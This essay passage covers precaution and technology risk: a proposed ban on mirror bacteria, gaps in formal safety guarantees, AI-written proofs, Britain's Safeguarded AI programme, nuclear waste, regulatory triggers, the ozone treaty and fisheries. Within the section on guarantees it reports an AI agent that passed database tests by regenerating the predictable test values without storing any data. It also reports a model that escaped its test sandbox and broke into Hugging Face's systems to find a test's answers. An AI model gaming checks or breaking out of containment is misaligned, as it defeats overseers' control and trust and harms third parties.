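The authors want to stop before anyone creates the first mirror organism because they do not trust any safeguard after that. Engineers could make the bacterium depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, which is the safeguard Bostrom suggested for self-replicating robots. But evolution or human error could defeat it, and once someone had made a contained mirror bacterium, removing its safeguards would be comparatively easy. Other laboratories could also copy the method and leave the safeguards out. Drugs and resistant crops might protect some people and fields, but nobody could treat whole ecosystems.

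In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) expect adaptive governance to provide little protection against mirror life, because there are few reliable early warning signs and the first successful experiment might also be the point at which containment becomes impossible. In the terms of viability theory, the last viable state may come before there is any organism to monitor.

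Mirror bacteria fit Gardiner's conditions unusually well. Nobody can give a reliable probability of the worst outcome, that outcome is plainly unacceptable, and people would give up little by not making the bacteria. Mirror molecules may make longer-lasting drugs, and mirror bacteria could serve as factories for them, but chemists can make the molecules without the bacteria. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) likewise finds few foreseeable benefits beyond satisfying curiosity and technical ambition. Stirling's question about alternatives also supports a ban on making the organisms. So does Steel's consistency test, since there is no obvious way such a ban could cause a catastrophe, and the proposed ban would still allow mirror drugs and most research on synthetic cells.

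Whether the danger is realistic is more controversial. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Scientific American that a mirror bacterium would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) quotes Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, who stresses that nobody knows whether one would be viable or competitive outside tightly controlled conditions. These doubts are serious, but they add to the uncertainty more than they show that the organism would be safe. Researchers can also investigate part of the question without building the organism, by studying how mirror molecules interact with immune systems, as Adamala and colleagues suggest.

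Ellington also compared the proposal to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime thirty years later. The comparison is weak, because a ban on transistors would have given up enormous benefits that nothing else could supply. Ellington makes a stronger, related point in worrying that governments may respond clumsily and stifle useful work. The biochemist and pharmaceutical founder Sven Klussmann, quoted in Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*, likewise thinks the risks are worth considering but warns against restricting research too early.

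This worry affects where mirror-life research should stop. Adamala and colleagues would prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. According to WHO, some scientists would stop earlier, at the mirror ribosome (ribosomes make a cell's proteins). A group including John Evans and Craig Callender proposed points at which researchers must pause and deliberate. In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, a physical scientist at RAND replies that deliberation among responsible researchers is not enough. The scientist argues that people who want to cause a catastrophe cannot do the foundational research themselves, so legitimate laboratories should stop early enough that nobody else can finish the work, even if that means giving up some useful science.

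The reply also shows how maximin and Bostrom's rule differ in practice. If one country gives up mirror bacteria, someone elsewhere may still build them, so the country's worst outcome is the same whatever it does. Maximin therefore gives it no reason to refrain. Bostrom's rule does, because each laboratory that avoids the work makes the catastrophe less likely. Maximin supports a ban only if the ban covers everyone and everyone obeys it.

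The decisions since 2024 have been mostly voluntary. Some of the scientists who issued the warning had worked towards mirror cells themselves and gave it up, and *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that the group does not believe anyone is actively trying to make mirror bacteria. Slides that the group prepared for the US National Academies quote a report in *Science* on a conference at which nobody argued that the benefits of mirror life outweigh the risks. The British government's advice note, *Mirror life*, summarises a January 2025 discussion of the need to separate research on mirror components from research on anything that can replicate itself.

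International bodies have so far offered advice. In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* called for a global forum to define "red lines" well before the technology is feasible. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which could lead to stronger action by governments. It has since convened a policy working group whose co-chairs include the president of the European Research Council and the head of a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen. In July 2026, Kalra and colleagues were still urging the United States to commit clearly to not developing mirror life, and to start work on legislation and treaties immediately because both take so long.

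The ban on mirror life that Adamala and colleagues propose combines two versions of the precautionary principle. As in the Wingspread statement, the burden of proof falls on those who want to proceed, and the ban would lapse only if compelling evidence showed that mirror life posed no extraordinary danger. As in the European Commission's version, regulators would regularly review the restrictions on enabling research as science opened new routes to a mirror organism. They could tighten or loosen those restrictions as long as nobody had made such an organism.

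## How far a guarantee can be trusted

Society would lose little by giving up mirror bacteria, so a ban can be justified without a precise estimate of the danger. Most technologies are more valuable, and their developers may offer a proof or a calculated bound as a reason to proceed. Such a guarantee holds only relative to its specification and world model, and only for the system that was checked.

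### Three gaps

A system with a valid proof can still be unsafe for any of three reasons. The specified property may differ from what people want (a specification gap), the world model may omit something that matters (a model gap), or the system people build and run may differ from the one they verified (an implementation gap).

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent whose task was to make a database faster. Its version ran six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the data. The values in the tests were predictable, so the program regenerated them on request. Nobody had specified that a database must keep whatever its users put in, because it seemed too obvious to write down. There was also a model gap, because real users' data are not predictable.

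A specification can also be so wrong that a proof based on it shows nothing. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a test of AI systems that translate mathematics into formal logic. The system received a deliberately false claim, that if 3^x = 5 then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the right answer is 45). Its translation added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false claim became provable. The paper also cites a study in which an AI agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. The software accepted 89.5% of them as well formed, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original.

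The Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954 is an example of a model gap. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Fallout hit parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. According to *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), the designers understood the underlying physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

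Implementation gaps arise easily when engineers prove something about a simplified description of a program. Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude to describe Etcd, a program that keeps copies of data consistent across several computers. Claude essentially reproduced the textbook description of the algorithm Etcd is based on. The description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd itself. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real code.

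Engineers can close the implementation gap by verifying the finished product, at least for software. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that the other two gaps are closed. People often recognise unacceptable behaviour only when they see it, so no list of requirements captures everything they want. Adding detail to a world model doesn't show that nothing important is still missing, and the world keeps changing, partly because of the new system. There are narrow exceptions, such as a circuit that adds two eight-bit numbers. It has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and a specification can state the right answer for all of them. But this specification covers only the arithmetic, and a claim that the chip works when hot would need a larger model.

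Dalrymple and colleagues would reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty and deliberately cover more possibilities than the modellers expect. This helps when modellers know what they are unsure about. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test also predicted a range of yields, but the actual yield was almost twice the top of that range.

### When the safety argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues give a formula for how much a possible mistake matters. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

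P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A safety report supplies only P(X | A), the risk if its own argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would be one in 1,000 if it were. The total is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the stated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

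The table shows the effect of other assumptions, with the stated risk fixed at one in a billion.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | about 2 in 1 billion |

A smaller stated risk would barely change the first three rows. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in connection with particle colliders. Even with that figure, the overall risk would still be one in a million if the chance of a flaw were the same as in the worked example.

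It is hard to measure how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if they examined all of them as closely as the leading journals do. This is a crude guide, since many flawed papers are never retracted and physics may have fewer errors than medicine. But it suggests that a flaw rate of one in 1,000 is not especially pessimistic.

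The safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, at Brookhaven in New York State, had a flaw. Some people feared that the collider might create "strange matter", which could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars we see, and one influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that analysis. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the analysis would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which is far higher than the limit it placed on the risk.

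After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Even if such disasters were common, anyone able to consider the question would be on a planet that had escaped them. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and bounded the risk at less than one in a trillion per year. The original conclusion therefore still held, but experts had relied for years on a flawed argument.

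One objection is that a flaw might equally mean that the true risk is lower than stated. That is possible when the stated risk is moderate, but a stated risk of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion. Another objection is that applying the formula would rule out every action, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no known mechanism connects the two, so not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the one-in-a-billion figure is right, the remaining 10% raises the estimate to about one in ten million.

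The formula's least reliable input is the risk if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is usually harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw. Anyone can get an alarming result by choosing a high value for this input. The formula is more useful for finding ways to reduce the overall risk than for calculating it exactly.

One way to make a guarantee more reliable is to add an independent argument. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the overall risk in the worked example falls to about two in a billion. A later study of the Large Hadron Collider took this approach, using three arguments: any tiny black holes would evaporate; if they did not, they would be unable to lose their electric charge; and if they neither evaporated nor kept their charge, they would have destroyed dense stars that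 astronomers can still observe. But arguments can share mistakes, just as the DC-10's three hydraulic systems shared a vulnerable place in the tail. If one in a hundred flaws affects both arguments, the overall risk is about twelve in a billion.

The other way is to make a flaw less dangerous by limiting how widely people use the technology, watching for violated assumptions and preparing to stop using it. These are the methods of adaptive governance, used here to strengthen a guarantee. They help little if even the first failure is irreversible.

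The risk from a flawed guarantee also depends on whether anyone or anything is searching for the flaw. Nothing in a collider searches for mistakes in its safety report, so the experiment can easily be harmless even if the report is flawed. Hackers do search for mistakes, and an AI system that tries millions of ways to reach a goal is in effect doing the same. Krentsel and colleagues report that in July 2026, an OpenAI model undergoing a cybersecurity test exploited a previously unknown flaw in its supposedly isolated test environment. It reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. For systems like this, the risk if an assumption is wrong is probably far higher than one in 1,000.

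### What machines can now prove

Advocates of guaranteed safe AI predicted in 2024 that AI would take over most of the work of writing proofs, and for ordinary software this has happened. The standard comparison is seL4, the core of a secure operating system. Its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem.

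The project started from existing "fuzz tests", which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned the tests into theorems about every input up to a certain size, far more than any computer could try, and a small proof checker confirmed the results. The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that it produced about 180 million lines of proof and that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs the tests had missed.

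EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes theorems limited to 239 test programs and inputs under 64 megabytes. They assume a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory, a RISC-V processor and a mathematical model of how Linux behaves. Within those limits, the programs will not crash, misuse memory or fail their own internal checks, but they could still consistently return wrong answers.

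The seL4 proof established much more, because it showed that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. The two projects' costs are therefore not directly comparable, although costs have clearly fallen a great deal. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression program, follows its published standard. That proof is closer to the seL4 team's.

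The proofs apply to compiled programs, the instructions that the processor executes. This narrows the implementation gap because a mistake by the compiler, the software that translates a programmer's code into those instructions, can no longer invalidate the result. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) described a similar proof for a complete Linux program on x86, the processor type in most desktop computers and servers. Keles (2026) welcomes this approach in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* but notes that people must still trust the models of the processor and of Linux. Keles wants engineers to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

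Verified software has done well under attack, and its failures have mostly come from the parts that the proofs left out. According to kirancodes.me, ten AI agents built and verified a version of zlib. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports a test that ran the program 105 million times and found no memory errors in its own code. The test found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered, including one in the underlying software the program runs on. An earlier American military project put verified components, including seL4, into real vehicles, among them a crewed helicopter, and they withstood sustained attempts to break in.

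Proof works well in pure mathematics, where there is hardly any gap between a formal statement and what it is meant to capture. Claude took 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). The theorem fits on one line, so mathematicians can easily check that it was stated correctly, and it makes no claim about the physical world. An AI system that advises millions of people has no comparably short specification.

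Kleppmann (2025) notes in *Prediction* that a proof checker rejects any invalid proof an AI system invents. Nothing similar rejects a bad specification or a bad world model, so people have to inspect both. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk comes from these two sources. The 2026 results concern conventional programs, and nobody has proved that a leading AI model will itself behave acceptably in the open world.

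### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The most ambitious attempt to extend guarantees to advanced AI is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, lead author on the guaranteed-safety proposal, and aimed to show that powerful AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields, such as running an electricity grid, under mathematical guarantees. Success would help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a verified system that controls what the AI can do.

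In November 2025, ARIA dropped its plan to fund a dedicated team to train AI systems for the modelling and proving. General-purpose AI was improving so fast that Dalrymple expected it to acquire these abilities anyway. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls thinking that the agency would probably select none of the applicants. ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed and moved the £18 million to tooling, the open-source software that people and AI agents use to write and check models, specifications and proofs.

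ARIA later dropped a second round of demonstrations in physical systems as well. Its *Safeguarded AI* explains that these were meant to show a much safer way of giving people access to AI than a general-purpose chatbot. The plan relied on the possibility that developers would not make high-risk AI openly available, a hypothesis ARIA considers falsified.

In May 2026 Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. She judges timely international consensus on gatekeepers "less likely" and turns the programme towards societal resilience, beginning with cybersecurity. Verified software would help power grids, water systems and other essential services withstand attacks, including those by people using AI. The aim, like Wildavsky's, is to cope with dangers that nobody managed to prevent, but the method is still mathematical proof.

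The programme gives some evidence about feasibility. AI became able to produce proofs in bulk sooner than the programme's designers expected, although this had looked like the hardest technical part in 2024. The political part went worse, because a gatekeeper protects everyone only if every developer of dangerous AI uses one. Better mathematics does not meet that condition, which is the greatest threat to the guaranteed-solution approach in a competitive industry.

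ARIA dropped the larger demonstrations before running them, so its change of course does not show that verified gatekeepers are technically impossible. Progress in cybersecurity also does not show that the method will extend to medicine, politics or human behaviour. Ammann's open questions include how quickly any such extension could happen and how far the programme can rely on AI systems that may not be trustworthy. The work on tooling continues, and the programme runs until the end of 2027.

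### A guarantee for a million years

Nuclear waste disposal is an older test of how far a guarantee can be trusted. Spent reactor fuel stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years, much longer than any institution has lasted, so a repository must eventually keep people safe without anyone looking after it.

The United States tried to establish this in advance for Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Environmental Protection Agency first set a radiation limit that applied for 10,000 years. In 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the 10,000-year cut-off because Congress had told the agency to follow the National Academy of Sciences, whose experts had found no scientific basis for it. Under the agency's 2008 rule, the repository may expose a person living nearby to at most 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and 100 millirem a year after that, up to a million years. Americans receive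 roughly 300 millirem a year from natural sources. The Department of Energy's model predicted a peak average dose of about 2 millirem a year, far below either limit.

The rule made the calculation possible by fixing much of the world model. The department had to assume that human society, biology and technology would stay as they are today, but allow for changes in climate and geology. The exposed person in the calculation eats like the area's present residents and drinks two litres of local well water a day. These assumptions are reasonable, since nobody can forecast how people will live in 500,000 years, but they mean that the guarantee covers a hypothetical person.

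The calculation also assumed that titanium shields would keep water off the waste containers. Workers would have installed the shields only when they were ready to close the repository, about a century after it opened. If a later government had decided to save money by leaving them out, the model would not have matched the actual repository.

An accident at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico shows that this concern is realistic. The plant is a repository for waste from the nuclear weapons programme, and the Environmental Protection Agency certified in 1998 that it met the rules for containing that waste for 10,000 years. In February 2014, fifteen years after it opened, a drum burst and some radioactive material reached the surface. Department of Energy investigators found that workers at Los Alamos had packed the drum with organic cat litter instead of mineral litter, and the organic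 litter had reacted with the waste. The repository accepted no new waste for about three years. The accident happened because people did not do what the safety case assumed. It did not refute the long-term model, which concerned rock and water after closure.

The US National Research Council had recommended a different approach, "adaptive staging", in *One Step at a Time* (2003). Managers stop at planned decision points to review what they have learned, rather than following a path fixed at the outset, which the report called "linear staging". They may then continue, change the design or reverse a step, which can mean removing the waste. They also keep a written safety case and update it at each stage. The committee still wanted permanent underground disposal and did not propose relaxing the safety standard.

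Canada built its policy on similar ideas. Its Nuclear Waste Management Organization proposed "Adaptive Phased Management" in 2005, and the government adopted it two years later. The organisation considered only places that volunteered. It will monitor the buried fuel for decades and keep it retrievable, leaving later generations to decide when to close the repository.

The Department of Energy applied for a licence for Yucca Mountain in 2008, but the Obama administration, facing strong opposition from Nevada, moved to abandon the project in 2010, and Congress then stopped funding it. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff finished their technical review in 2015 and found that the design met the long-term safety requirements, though the department still lacked some of the necessary land and water rights. The licensing hearings, suspended in 2011, had not resumed by 2025. In Canada, the organisation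 chose a site in north-western Ontario in November 2024, after the town of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation had agreed to go forward. The project still needs federal approval and is not expected to open before the early 2040s.

Canada has not buried any fuel yet, so staged disposal has not been shown to be safer. Its advantage so far is political, and probably comes largely from asking for consent. Yucca Mountain stalled even though reviewers accepted its long-term calculations, so a guarantee that satisfies experts may not satisfy the people who have to live with it.

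Staging also does not remove the need for a guarantee. Retrieving the fuel gets harder once workers seal the tunnels, and after a few centuries perhaps nobody will be monitoring the site. Canada must still argue that the closed repository will be safe for about a million years. The staged approach lets engineers compare their model with decades of measurements before they rely on it completely, but most of the relevant processes take far longer.

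### Measuring how often guarantees fail

The two schools disagree about the chance that a carefully checked guarantee is wrong. People could partly measure this chance, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody kept track of it. Now that AI produces proofs in bulk, a public register could record each guarantee, its assumptions, every later failure, and whether the failure came from a gap in the specification, model or implementation.

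By the same statistical rule that applies to testing, about 3,000 guarantees would have to survive thorough scrutiny without a single flaw before anyone could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 is flawed. If none of Anthropic's 239 results ever failed, that would justify 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1.3% are flawed. Even that limit is too optimistic, because all 239 rely on the same models of RISC-V and Linux, and one mistake in those models could affect every proof.

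Regulators could also measure how well reviewers find mistakes by planting flaws in realistic safety cases and counting how many the reviewers miss. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team try to assess the risk objectively while a second team, acting as devil's advocates, tries to show that there is a danger. They also want other people to repeat the calculations independently. Where possible, they would test a model by comparing its predictions with what happens in smaller, more common accidents.

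The most informative evidence would come from a guarantee about a system that is harder to model than software. Suppose a verified controller ran part of a real electricity grid for ten years, and dangerous events stayed within a bound published beforehand. Critics would then have to concede that useful world models are possible outside closed domains. But if failures kept arising from things the model left out, however much detail engineers added, advocates would have to accept that more effort does not narrow the gap between the model and the real system.

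A good record with power grids would be weak evidence about the first system of an entirely new kind, because nobody could tell whether the new system's safety argument resembled the earlier ones. The overall risk could be as low as one in a billion only if a flaw were extremely unlikely or almost harmless. A new technology will not have the record needed to show that flaws are that rare, so much of its safety depends on whether people could discover a flaw and stop in time.

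## Whether governance can learn and act in time

Whether people can stop a danger in time depends on how fast it grows and how long they take to notice it, decide on a response and make that response work.

### How early the trigger must be

Suppose that a danger doubles every d months, and that T months pass between the day it reaches the trigger and the day the response takes effect. In the meantime it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d). If X is the level at which the harm becomes irreversible, the trigger can be no higher than

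X × 2^(−T/d).

A danger that doubles every three months will double four times before a twelve-month response can stop it, so the trigger can be no higher than one sixteenth of the dangerous level. The table gives the highest workable trigger for other cases, as a percentage of the dangerous level.

| Time to respond | Danger doubles every 3 months | Every 12 months | Every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
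| 3 months | 50% | 84% | 98% |
| 12 months | 6.25% | 50% | 93% |
| 36 months | 0.02% | 12.5% | 81% |

The response time includes the time it takes to detect the danger as well as the time it takes to pass a law. If a regulator measures the danger once a quarter, the danger may reach the trigger the day after a measurement, which adds up to three months to the response time. In the first example, this delay lowers the trigger from 1/16 to 1/32 of the dangerous level. If the measurements might also show only half of the true danger, the trigger falls to 1/64.

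The evidence at such low levels is weak. Suppose a technology would cause 32 serious incidents a month at the dangerous level, and therefore 2 a month at one sixteenth of it. Unrelated causes produce another 2 a month on average, so the regulator has to distinguish an average of 4 incidents from an average of 2. If incidents occur at random and the regulator acts after any month with at least 4, a harmless technology will set off a false alarm about once every seven months. The regulator will still miss a dangerous one 43% of the time in the month it reaches the trigger. At half the dangerous level, the average would be 18 incidents, which nobody could overlook, but only three months would remain.

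Over a year, this rule would wrongly flag about 84% of harmless technologies. In the earlier worked example, a test that caught half of the dangers was no longer worth waiting for once its false-alarm rate reached about 22%. Mengesha (2026) points out in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that false alarms also make later warnings less credible and create pressure to relax the rules. The regulator could collect several months of data before acting, but it would then respond more slowly.

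Shortening the response time is usually better. If officials have already chosen the measure, obtained the legal power and rehearsed its use, as planners do with adaptive pathways, they might need three months instead of twelve. The trigger can then rise from one sixteenth of the dangerous level to one half, where the evidence is clear. Slowing the technology so that the danger doubles every six months would raise the trigger only to one quarter. Regulators can also start with a light measure, such as requiring extra tests, and keep more burdensome ones for a higher trigger, so that false alarms do less damage.

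### The Montreal Protocol

The best example of learning in time is the protection of the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foams, solvents and spray cans, but these chemicals destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere.

The warning about CFCs came partly by accident. The chemist F. Sherwood Rowland recalled in a Nobel lecture that James Lovelock had invented an extremely sensitive detector and used it to find that the air contained roughly as much of one CFC as industry had ever made. Lovelock was interested in using the gases to trace air movements, and wrote in 1973 that they posed "no conceivable hazard", according to *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*. A year later, Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that ultraviolet light breaks CFCs apart high in the atmosphere and releases chlorine, which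 destroys ozone.

The United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, but public concern faded. In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that continued production of the two main CFCs at the 1977 rate would eventually reduce ozone by 5 to 7%. A government that trusted this estimate had little reason to hurry. In 1985 Joseph Farman and colleagues reported a drastic loss of ozone over Antarctica, at times far greater than scientists had calculated. According to the Nobel Prize press release on Rowland and Molina's work, international negotiations on CFCs had no real urgency before this discovery.

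Governments signed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* in September 1987, while scientists were still working out what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. It originally required industrialised countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs from the 1986 level. This would not have been enough, because CFCs last so long that even halved emissions would have kept increasing the amount in the atmosphere. Later revisions required industrialised countries to end consumption by 1996, except for essential uses, and developing countries to do so by 2010.

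The treaty made such revisions unusually easy. Expert panels assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years. The parties can use these assessments to "adjust" the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) requires them to try to agree unanimously first. If they can't, a two-thirds majority is enough, as long as it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. An adjustment binds every party without ratification, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

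The parties to the Montreal Protocol adjusted its limits on ozone-depleting substances at seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. One set of adjustments, agreed in Copenhagen in November 1992, was binding on all parties and due to take effect ten months later, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. The treaty itself had come thirteen years after the 1974 hypothesis that CFCs deplete the ozone layer. Where a quick response is likely to be needed, the institution should therefore be built before the warning arrives.

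The danger also grew slowly. *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* describes a simulation of a world without the treaty, in which the chlorine reaching the ozone layer increases by 3% a year until 2065. Ozone losses become very large, and another model shows a possible collapse of the ozone layer around mid-century. At 3% a year, chlorine doubles in about 23 years. The industrialised countries took 22 years to go from the hypothesis to ending their CFC consumption, so a trigger set at about half the dangerous level would have been early enough. If the danger had doubled every three years, the same response would have needed a trigger below 1% of that level.

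### How much was luck

A few large chemical companies, led by DuPont, made most of the world's CFCs, so governments had few producers to persuade or watch. Those companies could also sell the substitutes, which made a ban much less threatening to them.

Some of the first substitutes for CFCs also damaged ozone, though less, and many of their successors are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties to the Montreal Protocol later brought both groups under the treaty, as advocates of adaptive governance would want. They also restricted trade with countries that stayed out and set up a fund to help developing countries comply, so the wide participation owed a good deal to the treaty's design as well as to the structure of the industry.

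Luck limited the harm from ozone depletion. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) projects that, if countries keep to present policies, the ozone layer will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The harm was therefore long-lasting but not permanent. The worst loss also appeared over Antarctica, which is nearly uninhabited, so it gave warning before similar loss could harm cities and farms.

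Paul Crutzen, who shared the *Nobel Prize in Chemistry 1995* with Molina and Rowland, concluded in his prize lecture that humanity had been "very lucky". Bromine destroys ozone much more efficiently than chlorine, atom for atom. If industry had built its refrigerants and sprays around bromine, Crutzen thought, there could have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause. Nobody had chosen chlorine to protect the ozone layer, and if industry had used bromine instead, the institutions that later worked so well would have come too late.

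In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson treats ozone depletion as one of the difficult cases because the mechanism of harm was new. Regulators often know what to measure when a new technology harms people in a familiar way, but when the mechanism is new, sincere scientific doubt mixes with arguments from people who profit from delay. On this view, a technology's novelty matters less than whether anyone understands how it could do harm. This seems right, and it is discouraging for the governance of technologies whose worst effects nobody has yet seen.

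Even now, someone who looked only at the ozone holes of 2025 and 2026 could conclude that the treaty was failing, although decades of measurements show that it is working. The 2025 hole was small, but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to NOAA (2026), the US agency that measures it with NASA. It was large because the polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica, was unusually strong. If ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 concentrations, the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger.

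The Montreal Protocol exempts chemicals that factories use to make other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that these emissions are slowing the recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) puts the possible delay, including the effect of space debris, at up to a decade. The parties can still correct the assumption, but only because people kept measuring the air after the problem seemed solved. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports the World Meteorological Organization's warning that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing.

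### When doubt favours exploitation

Fisheries managers had warnings too, and often did not act on them. Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters argue in *Uncertainty, Resource Exploitation, and Conservation* (1993) that this is the normal outcome. The prospect of wealth gives people political power, which they use to keep exploiting the resource. Scientists cannot run controlled experiments on a whole ocean, so they seldom agree about its limits. Fish numbers also vary so much naturally that nobody can detect overfishing until it is severe and often irreversible.

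Uncertainty then tends to push limits too high. Suppose scientists estimate that the largest sustainable catch is between 60,000 and 140,000 tonnes, with every value equally likely. A minister who sets the limit at 100,000 tonnes will set it too high half the time. One who chooses 120,000 to protect jobs is still within the scientific range, but will set it too high three-quarters of the time. If later ministers do the same, the errors add up and the stock shrinks. *Incorporating Uncertainty into Fishery Models* reports that managers and politicians who received a range of estimates frequently chose quotas from the risky end.

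Ludwig and colleagues also describe a "ratchet effect". In good years people buy more boats and build more processing plants. When catches return to normal, the industry asks for help, and governments pay subsidies to save jobs and investments, which keeps too many boats at sea. Governments continue to revise their policies, but nearly every revision makes the next reduction in fishing harder.

When Californian scientists recommended an annual limit on sardine catches, the industry found other scientists who said that overfishing such a species was virtually impossible. The fishery later collapsed. Companies then turned to Peruvian anchoveta for fish meal, and catches fell from 10 million tonnes to almost nothing within a few years. Experts still disagreed about how much fishing and El Niño each contributed to that collapse. Even when experts agree, that may not be enough to prompt action.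 Farmers in ancient Sumer had to replace wheat with barley because irrigation had made the soil salty. In 1899 E. W. Hilgard warned that irrigation would do the same in California, but people ignored him.

Ludwig and colleagues conclude that managers cannot find the sustainable catch without first exceeding it, because they have to estimate it from how the stock responds to different levels of fishing. For severe risks, this is the most troubling part of the argument. A fishery may recover from overfishing, but a society cannot use the same method to find a limit when exceeding it once would do irreversible harm.

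Later evidence supports the claim about bias. Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, compared scientists' original estimates of the quantity of fish in 230 fisheries with later, better-informed estimates for the same years. The original estimates were generally too high for overfished stocks. Some stocks that seemed to be recovering were static or still declining, so managers might have allowed larger catches when they needed to reduce them.

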